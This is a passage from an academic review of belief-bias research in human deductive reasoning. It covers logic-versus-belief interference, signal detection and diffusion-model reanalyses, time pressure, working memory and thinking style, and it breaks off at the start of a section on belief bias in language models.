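|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trippas, simple syllogisms | 90% | 4.5 | 0.27 | 62% |
| Trippas, complex syllogisms | 63% | 11 | 0.29 | 57% |
| Stupple and Ball, easy figure | 60% | 19.5 | 0.52 | 62% |
| Stupple and Ball, harder figure | 66% | 32 | 0.94 | 73% |

In Trippas's experiment, a constant threshold gap explains nearly all of the increase in the belief effect. If the complex group had had the same gap as the simple group, 0.27, its belief effect would have been about 10 points, close to the 11 that Trippas observed. Students made many more errors on complex syllogisms, but those errors were no more likely to go in the direction of belief. His estimates from individual students, 0.19 for the simple group and 0.28 for the complex group, are more consistent with a growing gap, but chance could easily produce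 a difference of that size.

A constant gap between the thresholds cannot explain Stupple and Ball's result, because it would have produced a belief effect of about 18 points in the harder figure, not 32. The thresholds seem to have moved apart, and more of the errors went in the direction of belief. Ceiling effects do not explain the result either, because accuracy was far from perfect in both figures. But the harder problems in this experiment produced more correct answers, so it is weak evidence that lower accuracy makes people rely more on belief.

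Trippas's data also allow a rough test of whether people use belief as an ideal reader would. An ideal reader's gap between the two thresholds is inversely proportional to d'. In the pooled data, d' averaged about 2.6 for simple syllogisms and 0.7 for complex ones. If both groups expected believability to predict validity equally well, a gap of 0.27 on the simple problems should have grown to about 1.0 on the complex ones, with a belief effect of around 35 points.

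The observed effect was less than a third of that. The difficulty of adjusting thresholds from one problem to the next cannot fully explain the shortfall, because each group saw only one level of difficulty. The students given complex syllogisms had 64 problems in which to notice that they were often close to guessing, yet they relied on belief about as much as students who were nearly always right.

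## When logic interferes with judgements of belief

In most belief-bias experiments, people judge whether a conclusion follows logically, and their beliefs interfere with that judgement. A few researchers have reversed the task, asking people whether a conclusion is believable and checking whether its logic interferes with their answers.

Under default-interventionist accounts, logic should interfere little, if at all, with judgements of belief, because belief supplies the faster answer. The later parallel account assumes that the simpler process finishes first. If so, logic should interfere more with judgements of belief on very easy arguments, and belief should interfere more with judgements of logic on hard ones.

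### The reversed task

The easiest arguments in these experiments use modus ponens, the inference "if p then q; p; so q". *The logic-bias effect* (Howarth, Handley and Walsh, 2015) gives this example: if it is raining then the street is dry; it is raining; so the street is wet. Someone judging logic should call the conclusion invalid, because the premises imply that the street is dry, while someone judging belief should call it believable, because rain makes streets wet. If the conclusion is "the street is dry", it is valid but unbelievable. Logic and belief agree when the first premise is "if it is raining then the street is wet".

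Handley, Newstead and Trippas (2011) introduced this method in *Logic, Beliefs, and Instruction*. Across five experiments, validity affected judgements of believability more than believability affected judgements of validity. In the first experiment, separate groups judged logic and belief. In the second, a cue before each problem indicated which judgement to make, and in the third and fourth, the cue appeared only with the conclusion. The result also held in the fifth, which used a range of simple and more complex arguments. In the later experiments, people also took longer to judge belief than logic.

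The first experiment is important because the people who judged only belief had no reason to consider the logic, whereas people who switch between the two judgements might work out both answers every time.

However, the belief judgement is harder than it sounds. To judge whether "the street is wet" is believable, people have to use the premise that it is raining while ignoring the premise next to it. The wording may also have encouraged people to use logic. In Howarth and colleagues' practice examples, the question began "does it follow that" under both instructions, and only the answer options mentioned believability.

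### From modus ponens to complex syllogisms

In 2017, Trippas and colleagues tested whether the balance between the two kinds of interference changes as arguments get harder. In their first experiment, 45 undergraduates judged 64 arguments, half of them modus ponens and half modus tollens ("if p then q; not q; so not p"), which people find harder. In one modus tollens problem, the premises are that if a child is happy, then it cries, and that the child laughs. Because the experimenters treated laughing and crying as opposites, it follows that the child is sad, but few people would believe that conclusion.

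In the second experiment, 84 undergraduates judged 64 syllogisms, half with one mental model and half with several. In both experiments, people learned which judgement to make only when the conclusion appeared.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The effect of conflict is accuracy on problems where logic and belief agree minus accuracy on problems where they conflict.

| | Judging belief: agree | Judging belief: conflict | Cost | Judging logic: agree | Judging logic: conflict | Cost |
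|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | 93 | 63 | 30 | 97 | 73 | 24 |
| Modus tollens | 91 | 67 | 24 | 86 | 69 | 17 |
| Simple syllogisms | 87 | 73 | 14 | 90 | 72 | 18 |
| Complex syllogisms | 85 | 76 | 9 | 71 | 50 | 21 |

On modus ponens, conflict between logic and belief harmed belief judgements more than logic judgements (p = .02), and on complex syllogisms it harmed logic judgements more (p = .03). The two effects did not differ significantly for modus tollens or simple syllogisms. This is roughly what a parallel account predicts, and the modus ponens result is hard to explain if belief-based responses always come first.

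People judged the logic of complex conflict problems correctly 50% of the time, the same as guessing would give. They weren't just guessing, though, because they got 71% right when belief pointed to the correct answer. They were also fairly confident about the conflict problems, averaging 2.32 on a scale from 1 (a guess) to 3 (certain).

As the arguments got harder, the interference of validity with belief judgements fell steadily, from 30 points to 9. The interference of belief with logic judgements, which is the belief effect, changed much less. It was 24, 17, 18 and 21 points from the easiest arguments to the hardest, so it was largest for the easiest. The balance between the two reversed because the effect of validity shrank, and these results do not show that belief bias grows with difficulty.

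The statistical evidence for the reversal is also weaker than the table suggests. Showing that complexity changes the balance within an experiment requires a three-way interaction between conflict, instructions and complexity. This interaction was marginal in the first experiment (p = .06) and absent in the second (p = .42). In raw percentages, the difference between the effects of conflict on belief and logic judgements was no smaller for modus tollens (7 points) than for modus ponens (6 points).

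Trippas and colleagues found a significant interaction when they combined the experiments (p = .009), but that analysis used only conflict problems. On complex syllogisms, people were less accurate at judging logic (71%) than belief (85%) even when the two did not conflict. Part of the combined result may therefore reflect the difficulty of complex syllogisms rather than interference from belief.

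The experiments are also hard to compare because the belief judgement changed too. In the first, people needed one of the premises to decide whether it is believable that a happy child laughs, whereas in the second they could judge "some yachts are not boats" without reading the premises, which contained nonsense words. This may be one reason why validity interfered less with belief judgements in the second experiment.

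### The same results as thresholds

The drops in accuracy when logic and belief conflict are differences between percentages, so they have the problems described earlier. Signal detection theory provides a rough check. If the two thresholds are equally far from the midpoint, the gap between them is z(accuracy when logic and belief agree) − z(accuracy when they conflict). For belief judgements, this gap measures how much a conclusion's validity changes people's willingness to call it believable.

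| | Validity's effect on belief judgements | Belief's effect on logic judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | 1.14 | 1.27 |
| Modus tollens | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Simple syllogisms | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Complex syllogisms | 0.33 | 0.55 |

On this scale, the reversal disappears. Belief disturbed logic judgements at least as much as validity disturbed belief judgements on every type of argument except modus tollens. Belief's effect on logic judgements was about twice as large for modus ponens as for any harder argument. The effect was slightly smaller for complex syllogisms than for simple ones, although it was larger when measured in percentage points.

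These values come from pooled answers, and the one for modus ponens would change a lot if its 97% accuracy shifted by a single point. But Trippas and colleagues tested their interactions in log odds, which also stretch differences near 100%. In log odds, the pooled modus ponens figures again show a larger drop in accuracy for logic judgements (about 2.5) than for belief judgements (about 2.1). Their model allows for differences between people, so its results may differ from the pooled figures, which are a reason for caution but not a refutation.

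Response times don't clearly support the idea that the faster process interferes with the slower one, either. In the first experiment, people took about as long to judge belief as logic. For simple syllogisms, they took longer to judge logic (9.7 seconds, against 8.2 for belief), so belief should have interfered more with judgements of logic than logic did with judgements of belief, but the interference was similar in both directions.

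### Reasoning while generating random numbers

If belief judgements are automatic, a second task that occupies working memory should not affect them. Howarth and colleagues tested this in three experiments by having some participants say a random number between 1 and 9 every second, in time with a metronome, while they solved the problems. This is demanding because people have to remember what they have said and avoid patterns.

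The first experiment used only modus ponens. Generating numbers lowered accuracy from 89% to 84% and raised the average response time from 5.9 to 8.3 seconds. These effects did not differ significantly between the two kinds of judgement. People were less accurate at judging belief (84%) than logic (90%).

For the second experiment, Howarth and colleagues added either-or arguments, such as "either the sun is yellow or it is blue; the sun is not yellow; so it is blue". They worried that people could judge modus ponens by checking whether the conclusion repeats the end of the first premise, which doesn't work for either-or arguments. Conflict again impaired belief judgements more than logic judgements (by 18 points compared with 6).

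The either-or arguments were harder than modus ponens, with 81% correct answers instead of 87%. If complexity gives belief more opportunity to interfere, conflict between logic and belief should have reduced the accuracy of logic judgements more for the either-or arguments. Instead, it reduced accuracy by about 3 points for either-or arguments and 8.5 for modus ponens, averaged across the groups with and without the second task. The overall effect of conflict was also significantly smaller for the harder arguments.

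In the third experiment, people judged only logic or only belief within each block of problems, so they didn't have to switch between the two from one problem to the next. This time the second task harmed logic judgements more, reducing their accuracy from 93% to 82%, while accuracy on belief judgements fell from 85% to 79%. People were also slightly quicker to judge belief. But conflict between logic and belief still lowered accuracy more for belief judgements (by 16 points) than for logic judgements (by 6).

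A simple race between two processes does not easily explain that combination, because the quicker judgement suffered more interference. Howarth and colleagues suggest that some people took a shortcut when they knew in advance that they had to judge belief, for instance by ignoring the first premise of a modus ponens argument, which would explain their speed. But people who ignored that premise could hardly have been misled by it, so the interference must have come from others.

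The third experiment also provides evidence on whether difficulty strengthens belief bias. The second task made logic judgements 11 points less accurate, but the belief effect was about 5.5 points with or without it, so the extra errors did not particularly follow belief. If the threshold gap had been constant, the effect should have grown as accuracy fell.

All three experiments excluded people who did badly on conflict problems, on the grounds that they had probably applied the wrong instructions. In the first experiment, this removed 17 of 90 participants. Some of them may have understood the task but been strongly biased, although the results for the full sample were similar.

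People who solved at least one problem on the Cognitive Reflection Test were better at judging logic in the second experiment than those who solved none (90% against 85%), but no better at judging belief. In the third experiment, conflict between logic and belief seemed to disturb their belief judgements more. Their accuracy fell by 18 points, compared with 11 for people who solved none, though the interaction was only marginal (p = .057). If the difference is real, people who are good at noticing an argument's structure may find it hard to ignore when judging belief.

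### How hard an argument can be and still interfere

In *Inference complexity and the logic bias effect in conditional reasoning*, Ricco, Von Monteza and colleagues (2025) studied the logic bias, in which logic interferes more with judgements of belief than belief does with judgements of logic. They looked for the point at which this bias disappears. In two experiments with college students, they crossed modus ponens and modus tollens with two ways of wording the conclusion. The complexity of an inference depended on its direction and on whether it involved a negation.

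The logic bias got smaller as complexity increased, and Ricco and colleagues found none for the most complex combination, modus tollens with normal wording. This is cleaner evidence than comparing conditionals with syllogisms, because every argument was an "if" argument. The result also suggests why Trippas and colleagues found a 7-point difference for modus tollens. Their problems used opposites such as "sad" in place of "not happy", which may have made them easier.

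The logic bias was stronger in people who scored higher on a questionnaire about open-minded, analytical thinking. It was weaker in people with a larger working memory, who may be better at keeping irrelevant information out of a judgement.

Response times in the ordinary task, where people judge only validity, point to a different limit. Two online experiments in 2018, with 185 people in the final analysis, used category versions of these inferences. The modus tollens version was "all dogs have legs; these animals don't have legs; so they are not dogs". When logic and belief conflicted, people spent about 9 seconds on the problems they got wrong, compared with about 6.3 seconds on problems they got right where logic and belief agreed. They seemed to notice that something was wrong with the conflict problems even though they gave the answer that fitted their beliefs.

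The slowdown was no smaller for modus tollens than for modus ponens. A Bayesian analysis of the 56 people who had made the relevant errors favoured a model without such a difference by about 11 to 1. So people still noticed the conflict when the inference was harder.

But on two invalid forms, the pattern reversed, and people spent less time on the conflict problems they got wrong. This is probably because people take longer over unbelievable conclusions, and conflict problems have unbelievable conclusions only when the argument is valid. Among problems with equally believable conclusions, conflict still slowed people down, but only from about 8.8 to 9.4 seconds.

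### Logic or matching words

These results have persuaded many psychologists that people have "logical intuitions", a fast and effortless sense of whether a simple argument is valid. In 2022, Ghasemi, Handley and colleagues challenged this view in *Logical intuition is not really about logic*, offering an explanation that gives people less credit for logic. Three of the researchers, Handley, Howarth and Thompson, had also produced the original evidence.

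In a valid modus ponens argument, the conclusion repeats a clause from the first premise, but in the invalid versions in these experiments, it contradicts that clause. People could therefore be responding to whether the wording matches, without assessing the logic.

Ghasemi and colleagues separated the two by using arguments that are all invalid but differ in whether the conclusion matches a clause in the first premise. One example is "If John is hungry, then he has eaten too little; he has eaten too little; so he is hungry." The conclusion doesn't follow, because John might have eaten too little and not be hungry, but it repeats the first clause. If the first premise is instead "If John is full, then he has eaten too little", the conclusion still doesn't follow, and it no longer matches.

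If people sense validity, they should find "he is hungry" equally believable in both arguments. But they found it more believable when the words matched, much as they do with arguments that really are valid.

Ghasemi, Handley and Stephens (2025), in *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?*, repeated this test with 202 students and added a short logic course halfway through, which explained why arguments like the one about John are invalid. The table shows their statistical model's estimates, in percentage points, of how much validity raised acceptance. For the arguments that are all invalid, it shows how much matching words raised acceptance.

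| | Judging logic: before | Judging logic: after | Judging belief: before | Judging belief: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid against invalid | 81 | 78 | 48 | 59 |
| Matching against not matching (all invalid) | 81 | 50 | 46 | 37 |

Before the course, matching words had almost exactly the same effect as real validity on both kinds of judgement. The course taught people to reject more of the invalid arguments with matching words when they judged logic, but it did not reliably reduce the effect of matching on their belief judgements.

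Students got only 67% of the test questions right in the first course. In a second experiment with 130 students, Ghasemi and colleagues used simpler arguments and made students who scored below 90% repeat the course, up to three attempts in all. The effect of matching on logic judgements then fell from 93 points to 21. Its effect on belief judgements again did not reliably change.

This is strong evidence that matching accounts for much of the interference, but the second experiment also partly supports logical intuition. When students judged belief, validity raised acceptance by 72 points, while matching alone raised it by 55. So something beyond matching seems to affect belief judgements, and Ghasemi and colleagues allow that logic may have a small influence.

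Another defence is that some people may read "if" as "if and only if", much as Revlin's students reversed "all A are B". On that reading, the matching argument about John is valid, and people who accept it are applying logic to a premise they have misread. The training results are evidence against this explanation, since people stopped accepting such arguments when they judged logic. They don't rule it out, because an hour in an experiment may not change how someone reads "if" when they aren't thinking about logic.

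Other researchers have raised similar doubts about related evidence. *Are logical intuitions only make believe* re-examines the finding that people like the conclusions of valid arguments more than those of invalid ones. In *A "logical intuition" based on semantic associations*, Mekik, Vivier and Markovits question whether people's discomfort with believable but invalid conclusions is a response to logical form, since people reason differently about arguments of the same form depending on what they know about the content.

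Surface cues may also have influenced responses even where the experimenters tried to remove them. In Howarth and colleagues' either-or arguments, the second premise and the conclusion together contain exactly one "not" when the argument is valid, and none or two when it is invalid. Participants could therefore have separated valid from invalid arguments by counting the "nots", without understanding "either ... or", although nobody has shown that they noticed this pattern.

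The syllogisms in the 2017 experiments have the same weakness, at least in the examples Trippas and colleagues provide. Among the simple ones, the valid conclusions begin with "no" and the invalid ones with "some". Among the complex ones, "some" applies to the same category in the premise and the conclusion only when the argument is valid. Evans and colleagues worried about this cue in 1983.

Such a cue could explain why interference from validity still lowered scores on belief judgements by 9 points for complex syllogisms, even though people could barely tell which were valid. It also complicates the comparison between easy and hard arguments, because a repeated clause in modus ponens is easier to spot than a repeated "some" in a syllogism. The interference may therefore have weakened because the cue was less obvious, regardless of how hard the logic was.

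## Time pressure, working memory and differences between people

Researchers can give everyone the same arguments, which avoids differences in wording and surface cues, and make the reasoning harder by hurrying people, for instance, or giving them something else to remember. They can also compare people who find the same arguments easy with people who find them hard.

### A ten-second limit

In 2005, Evans and Curtis-Holmes asked one group to judge syllogisms without a time limit and a second group to judge them within ten seconds. The group with the time limit showed a larger belief effect and gave fewer logically correct answers. Both differences were substantial and statistically significant. Default-interventionist accounts predict this result, because a time limit gives people less time to correct a quick answer based on belief.

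Ten seconds is not very short, however. Without a limit, Trippas's students took about 12 seconds over a complex syllogism, and Lambell and colleagues' students took 16 to 19 seconds over the 1983 problems. A ten-second limit probably interrupts much deliberate reasoning, but it can't show what people think in the first moments.

In *Fast logic?*, Bago and De Neys (2017) further object that if people make more errors when hurried, this shows only that correct answers take time. People who answer correctly may have worked on the logic from the start, rather than first thinking of the wrong answer and then rejecting it. (Bago and De Neys give the time limit as two seconds, but it was ten.)

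Time pressure may not always increase belief bias. Evans, Handley and Bacon reported in 2009 that showing people problems for a shorter time did not increase it.

### Belief as a head start or as evidence

Whether hurrying should increase the belief effect depends on how belief enters the decision. Diffusion models, which psychologists use to describe quick choices between two answers, can describe the possibilities precisely. In these models, a reader adds up noisy evidence until the total reaches b, when she accepts the argument, or −b, when she rejects it. The total changes at an average rate of v, which is positive for valid arguments and negative for invalid ones. A hurried reader has a smaller b than a careful one, so she decides on less evidence.

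If the total starts at x and the noise has a variance of 1 per unit of time, the probability that she accepts is

P = [1 − exp(−2v(b + x))] / [1 − exp(−4vb)]

Belief could shift the reader's starting point, x, above zero for believable conclusions and below zero for unbelievable ones. Alternatively, she could keep counting believability as evidence while she thinks, which would raise the drift rate, v, for believable conclusions and lower it for unbelievable ones.

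The next table uses invented values to compare these possibilities. Without any effect of belief, v is 0.5 for valid arguments and −0.5 for invalid ones. The value of b is 2 for a careful reader and 1 for a hurried one. Belief either moves the starting point by 0.3 or changes v by 0.1.

| | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable | Belief effect | Logic effect |
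|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head start, careful | 92% | 83% | 17% | 8% | 8 | 75 |
| Head start, hurried | 84% | 58% | 42% | 16% | 26 | 42 |
| Evidence, careful | 92% | 83% | 17% | 8% | 8 | 75 |
| Evidence, hurried | 77% | 69% | 31% | 23% | 8 | 46 |

The careful reader gives the same answers whether belief is a head start or a kind of evidence. When she hurries, the belief effect triples if belief is a head start, even though the head start itself is no bigger. If belief is a kind of evidence, the effect stays at 8 points, because she stops before either belief or logic has added much to the total. The increase that Evans and Curtis-Holmes found therefore fits a head start better, and belief need not have become more influential under pressure to produce it.

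### Remembering dots

De Neys (2006), in *Dual Processing in Reasoning*, made reasoning harder by giving people something else to remember. He gave 308 first-year psychology students at the University of Leuven eight syllogisms. Four were conflict problems, such as "All mammals can walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore, whales can walk." Before each syllogism, two groups saw a pattern of dots in a three-by-three grid for less than a second and had to reproduce it after answering. One group saw three dots in a row, which are easy to remember, and the other saw four scattered dots, which are harder. A third group saw no dots.

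The more demanding the dot pattern students had to remember, the worse they did on problems where logic and belief conflicted. Remembering dots had no detectable effect when logic and belief agreed. This suggests that the memory task didn't simply make the problems harder to read, since that should have lowered accuracy on both kinds of problem.

De Neys also tested whether people with a small working memory try to reason logically. If they relied only on belief, the dots should not have affected them. He measured working memory by how many words students could remember while doing sums, and divided the students into thirds. Compared with no dots, the four-dot pattern lowered performance on conflict problems by 13% in the top third, 16% in the middle third and 22% in the bottom third. The differences between these drops were not significant, and the drop in the top third was not quite significant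 by itself. But the students with the smallest working memories clearly did some logical reasoning, which the dots disrupted.

De Neys concluded that people all have the same two ways of reasoning but differ in how often they complete the slower one. He limited this conclusion to young, educated adults, because even his lowest scorers were well within the normal range. Young children or people with cognitive impairments might reason in a fundamentally different way.

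Remembering the dots seems to have made people rely more on belief, as well as lowering their sensitivity. If sensitivity had fallen while the gap between thresholds stayed the same, accuracy should also have fallen on the problems where logic and belief agreed, but De Neys found no such loss. Suppose accuracy stays at 90% when logic and belief agree and falls from 60% to 43% when they conflict. Then d' drops from about 1.5 to 1.1, and the threshold gap widens from about 1.0 to 1.5.

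However, there were only four problems of each kind, so a small drop in performance on the easier ones could have gone unnoticed. Generating random numbers also did not increase the belief effect in the third experiment by Howarth and colleagues. The arguments they used were mostly very short, which may have weakened the influence of belief.

### Asking for two answers

Evans and Curtis-Holmes compared different groups of people, as did De Neys when he varied the load. Bago and De Neys instead asked each person for two answers to every problem, to find out whether individuals start with a wrong answer and then correct it. They recruited 419 people online for four experiments, about half of whom had no education beyond high school. Each person judged eight short syllogisms, such as "all dogs have four legs; puppies are dogs; puppies have four legs", and solved eight problems about probability.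 Participants gave the first answer that came to mind, then saw the problem again and answered with no time limit.

People might ignore an instruction to answer without thinking, so in the second experiment they had to give their first answer within three seconds of seeing the conclusion. Bago and De Neys chose this limit because another group took 2.6 seconds on average just to read a syllogism's conclusion and click on an answer. In the third experiment, people had no deadline but held a pattern of four dots in memory while giving their first answer. In the fourth, they had both the deadline and the dots, which they had to remember until they had given their second answer.

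The table shows the percentage of conflict syllogisms in each category. The last column, calculated from the published percentages, gives the belief effect in people's first answers.

| | Right both times | Wrong both times | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong | Belief effect at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 35.1 | 54.7 | 6.7 | 3.5 | 39 |
| Deadline | 38.9 | 50.4 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 35 |
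| Dots | 46.2 | 43.5 | 7.4 | 3.0 | 29 |
| Deadline and dots | 49.7 | 43.1 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 21 |
| Average | 42.3 | 48.1 | 6.0 | 3.6 | 31 |

When people's final answer was right, their first answer had also been right about 88% of the time. They changed a wrong answer to a right one on only 6% of problems and a right one to a wrong one on 3.6%, so reconsidering improved accuracy by less than three points. Averaged over the experiments, the belief effect was about 31 points in the first answers and 30 in the final ones, and the logic effect rose only from 23 to 26.

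Some of the first answers must have been right by luck, because people had only two options. Suppose everyone either followed belief or guessed. To be right 77% of the time when logic and belief agreed, as they were, they would have had to guess on about 45% of problems. They would then have been right about 23% of the time when logic and belief conflicted, but their first answers to these problems were right 46% of the time. Luck could therefore account for about half of the correct first answers to conflict problems.

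These results are consistent with part of the default-interventionist account. People often give a quick answer based on belief, and nearly half the time they keep it. But slow correction seems to be rare, and most people who reached the right answer in these experiments did so without it. Bago and De Neys propose that people have quick intuitions based on both logic and belief, and that their answer depends on which intuition is stronger.

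They support this with confidence ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. When logic and belief conflicted, even people who were right both times were about five points less confident in their first answer than on problems where logic and belief agreed. People who later abandoned a right answer were about 25 points less confident. However, those who were wrong both times were not significantly less confident (p = .067), so the evidence that they sensed the logic is weaker.

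The first answers may also not have been entirely intuitive. Each premise was on the screen for at least two seconds before the conclusion appeared, so people had some time to think before the three-second limit began. They may have been reluctant to change an answer they had just given, which would make correction look rarer than it is when people answer only once.

A quick first answer can also be correct without being logical. In the example about puppies, the valid conclusion repeats the end of the first premise, whereas the conclusion of the invalid argument (all flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers) does not. People could therefore reach many of the correct answers through the matching that Ghasemi and colleagues described. Bago and De Neys compare the process behind quick correct answers to recognising a name on a list, which is easier than recalling it. They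 do not claim that people quickly work through the logic.

The last column of the table shows that the belief effect gets smaller as the pressure increases, which is surprising. Bago and De Neys also noticed that people who had to remember dots were right both times more often, and the differences among the experiments were significant for syllogisms. They asked everyone for a first thought, so people may have deliberated little even without a deadline or dots. That would explain why the belief effect didn't grow, but not why it shrank. It may have shrunk because the groups differed, since they recruited separately for each experiment. They also discarded problems on which people missed the deadline or forgot the dots, which removed about 17% of the data in the fourth experiment and may have left more answers from people who were coping well.

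### Why time pressure seems to have opposite effects

Evans and Curtis-Holmes found that a ten-second limit increased the effect of belief on how often people accepted conclusions. Trippas, Handley and Verde instead measured how well people told valid from invalid arguments, and reported in 2013 that under a ten-second limit this no longer depended on whether the conclusion was believable.

In the following invented example, a reader with plenty of time is better at judging arguments with unbelievable conclusions than those with believable ones. A time limit removes this difference and makes her worse at judging every argument. Her thresholds stay at c = −0.5 for believable conclusions and 0.5 for unbelievable ones.

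| | d', believable | d', unbelievable | Belief effect | Logic effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1.0 | 2.0 | 29 | 48 |
| Time limit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 37 | 17 |

The effect of belief on accuracy disappears, yet the belief effect rises by 8 points, because more arguments now fall between her two thresholds.

The experimental results also agree better when compared on the same measure. In Trippas's time-limit experiment, the belief effect averaged about 12 points without a limit and 15 with one. Evans and Curtis-Holmes also found an increase under a time limit, although the increase in Trippas's experiment was not reliable.

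In 2014, Trippas, Handley and Verde found that hard-to-read text seemed to remove the link between people's ability and the effect of belief on their accuracy. This result doesn't imply that hard-to-read text makes people less inclined to accept what they already believe.

### Working memory and intelligence

If occupying working memory increases belief bias, people with more working memory might show less of it. Robison and Unsworth (2017), in *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias*, tested this with 157 students in one experiment and 122 in another. They measured working memory with three tasks in which people remembered letters or positions while doing something else. They also tested fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, such as completing a series of patterns.

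The students judged four syllogisms of each type. Every valid one had the form "all X are Y, all Z are X, so all Z are Y", and every invalid one had the form "all X are Y, all X are Z, so all Y are Z". The second experiment added two valid and two invalid syllogisms with nonsense words. The acceptance rates below come from the published accuracy scores.

| | Valid accepted | Invalid accepted |
|---|---|---|
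| Experiment 1, believable | 87% | 50% |
| Experiment 1, unbelievable | 62% | 11% |
| Experiment 2, believable | 81% | 47% |
| Experiment 2, unbelievable | 71% | 18% |
| Experiment 2, nonsense | 77% | 46% |

The belief effect was 32 points in the first experiment and 19.5 in the second. Students treated nonsense conclusions almost exactly like believable ones, so most of the effect in the second experiment seems to come from their reluctance to accept conclusions they thought were false. This comparison uses only four nonsense problems per person, but it fits the view that readers usually accept a conclusion unless something makes them doubt it.

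Students with more working memory were more accurate overall (correlations of .23 and .31 with total score), but they didn't show a smaller belief effect. The correlation between working memory and this effect was close to zero for both valid and invalid arguments in both experiments. Bayesian analyses favoured no relationship with the belief effect by about 6 to 1 for working memory and 9 to 1 for fluid intelligence.

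These odds may overstate the evidence for no relationship. Each student answered only four problems of each type, so chance strongly affects each student's measured belief effect, which pulls any correlation towards zero. Signal detection theory also predicts only a modest relationship. If everyone had the same threshold gap, more accurate people would have a smaller belief effect, but working memory was only weakly related to accuracy.

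Earlier researchers had reported that more able people resist belief bias better. Robison and Unsworth point out that Stanovich and West's 1998 study used only conflict problems, so its more able participants may just have been better at syllogisms in general. Quayle and Ball's 2000 study had only 32 participants. However, Sá, West and Stanovich compared conflict problems with other problems in 1999 and found that ability was related to the difference between them. Robison and Unsworth cannot readily explain this result.

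De Neys had also found that working memory helped on conflict problems but made no difference on no-conflict problems. But almost everyone in his experiment did well on the no-conflict problems, which left little room for a larger working memory to help. Accuracy on those problems was between 81% and 89% in Robison and Unsworth's experiments, which left slightly more room. Robison and Unsworth add that De Neys combined students who had to remember dots with students who did not, so his result may not show how working memory capacity affects reasoning in ordinary conditions.

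Response times suggest that effort affected accuracy even though working memory didn't. In the first experiment, students who took longer on conflict problems got more of them right (r = .32). On the other problems, time and accuracy were unrelated. Taking longer helped mostly on valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Bago and De Neys found little benefit from extra time, but they gave it to people who had already answered.

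### Willingness to think

Some people can reason well but rarely do. Psychologists call the willingness to think a problem through "analytic cognitive style" and distinguish it from ability. The Cognitive Reflection Test is one measure of this willingness. In one of its problems, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents. The arithmetic for the right answer, 5 cents, is easy, but people have to question their first thought to reach it.

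Trippas, Pennycook and colleagues (2015), in *Better but still biased*, asked whether cognitive ability or thinking style explains why some people reason better about conclusions they doubt. If ability explains it, most people try to test these conclusions but only some succeed, whereas if style explains it, people differ mainly in how much they try. The researchers had 191 University of Waterloo students judge 64 complex syllogisms and rate their confidence, and measured their ability and style separately.

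When conclusions were believable, the students accepted 84% of valid arguments and 61% of invalid ones. When conclusions were unbelievable, they accepted 63% and 33%. Believability thus raised acceptance by an average of 24.5 percentage points. It had little effect on average accuracy, which was 66% for believable conclusions and 68% for unbelievable ones in the signal detection analysis (p = .078), but this effect varied between people. Ability and style both predicted how well students reasoned, but style accounted for the link between ability and better reasoning about unbelievable conclusions.

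This would help to explain why studies disagree about whether belief affects accuracy, since a sample with few reflective people should show no difference. But ability and style are hard to separate. Trippas and colleagues measured style with problems that have a tempting wrong answer, and ability with similar problems that don't. They used problems instead of questionnaires so that both measures would involve problem solving, as syllogisms do. They acknowledge that every such test requires some ability and some willingness. Conflict syllogisms also have a tempting wrong answer, so the style measure might predict performance on them because both require the same specific skill.

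Stupple and colleagues provide evidence that effort affects belief bias. When they divided people by how logically they answered, the least logical group showed strong belief bias and responded quickly. This fits the idea that these people gave the default answer without further thought, although they may instead have found the logic hard and given up.

People who think about an argument may go about it differently. Henry Markovits and colleagues distinguish a counterexample strategy from a statistical one. People using the counterexample strategy reject an argument as soon as they think of a case where the premises are true and the conclusion is false. People using the statistical strategy estimate how likely the conclusion is, given the premises, and accept it if it seems likely enough.

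Belief can easily influence a reasoner who uses the statistical strategy. When she reads the invalid cigarette argument, she will think of whisky and other addictive things, and find it very likely that some of them are not cigarettes. She has to ignore what she knows about the world to reach any other estimate. A counterexample reasoner can reject the argument by finding one case, however odd, in which expensive cigarettes are the only addictive things. Finding such a case takes working memory, and Robison and Unsworth describe a 2005 experiment in which people with more working memory seemed better at retrieving exceptions to "if" statements. Differences in strategy may therefore partly reflect differences in working memory capacity.

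### Whether able people have better intuitions

Most explanations of why intelligent people do better on conflict problems assume that they are better at overriding a first answer based on belief. In *Do Smart People Have Better Intuitions?*, Thompson, Pennycook and colleagues (2018) proposed that their first answers might be better too. This is consistent with an earlier study by Thompson and Johnson, which found that intelligence was related to both people's quick first answers and their considered ones.

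Thompson and colleagues used the task in which people judge either the logic or the believability of a conclusion. If belief always comes first, everyone should find believability easy to judge, and able people should have an advantage only when judging logic. If logic comes quickly to able people, it should interfere when they judge believability.

In the first experiment, 112 students at the University of Saskatchewan judged 64 arguments, half simple syllogisms and half either-or arguments. On conflict problems, students with higher capacity did better when judging logic than when judging belief, while those with lower capacity did better when judging belief.

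The second experiment, with 224 people, used probability problems instead of logic problems. In problems of this kind, a person described as strong might come from a group of 995 engineers and 5 boxers. The description suggests a boxer, but the group sizes make an engineer more likely. Higher-capacity people again found it harder to follow the stereotype than the numbers, and the half of the sample who had to answer under a strict deadline showed the same pattern. If higher-capacity people were relying on slow correction, the deadline should have weakened their preference for the numbers.

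The syllogisms in this study each needed only one mental model, and their invalid conclusions contradicted the premises. Able people may well have quick answers to problems this simple and still need time for complicated ones, as Trippas's time-limit results suggest. Some evidence also conflicts about which ability matters. Ricco and colleagues found that logic interfered less with judgments of belief in people with a larger working memory. Thompson and colleagues tested intelligence and numeracy instead. People who score well on those tests may have had more practice with arguments and numbers, which would make answers come to them faster without making them any better at ignoring those answers.

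## Belief bias in language models

People who check an argument written by a language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, are most likely to miss a mistake when the conclusion is believable. This matters more if models also have a belief bias, because their mistakes will then tend to lead to conclusions that readers already accept. If the mistakes were random, many would lead to odd conclusions that readers would question.

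### The first comparisons with people

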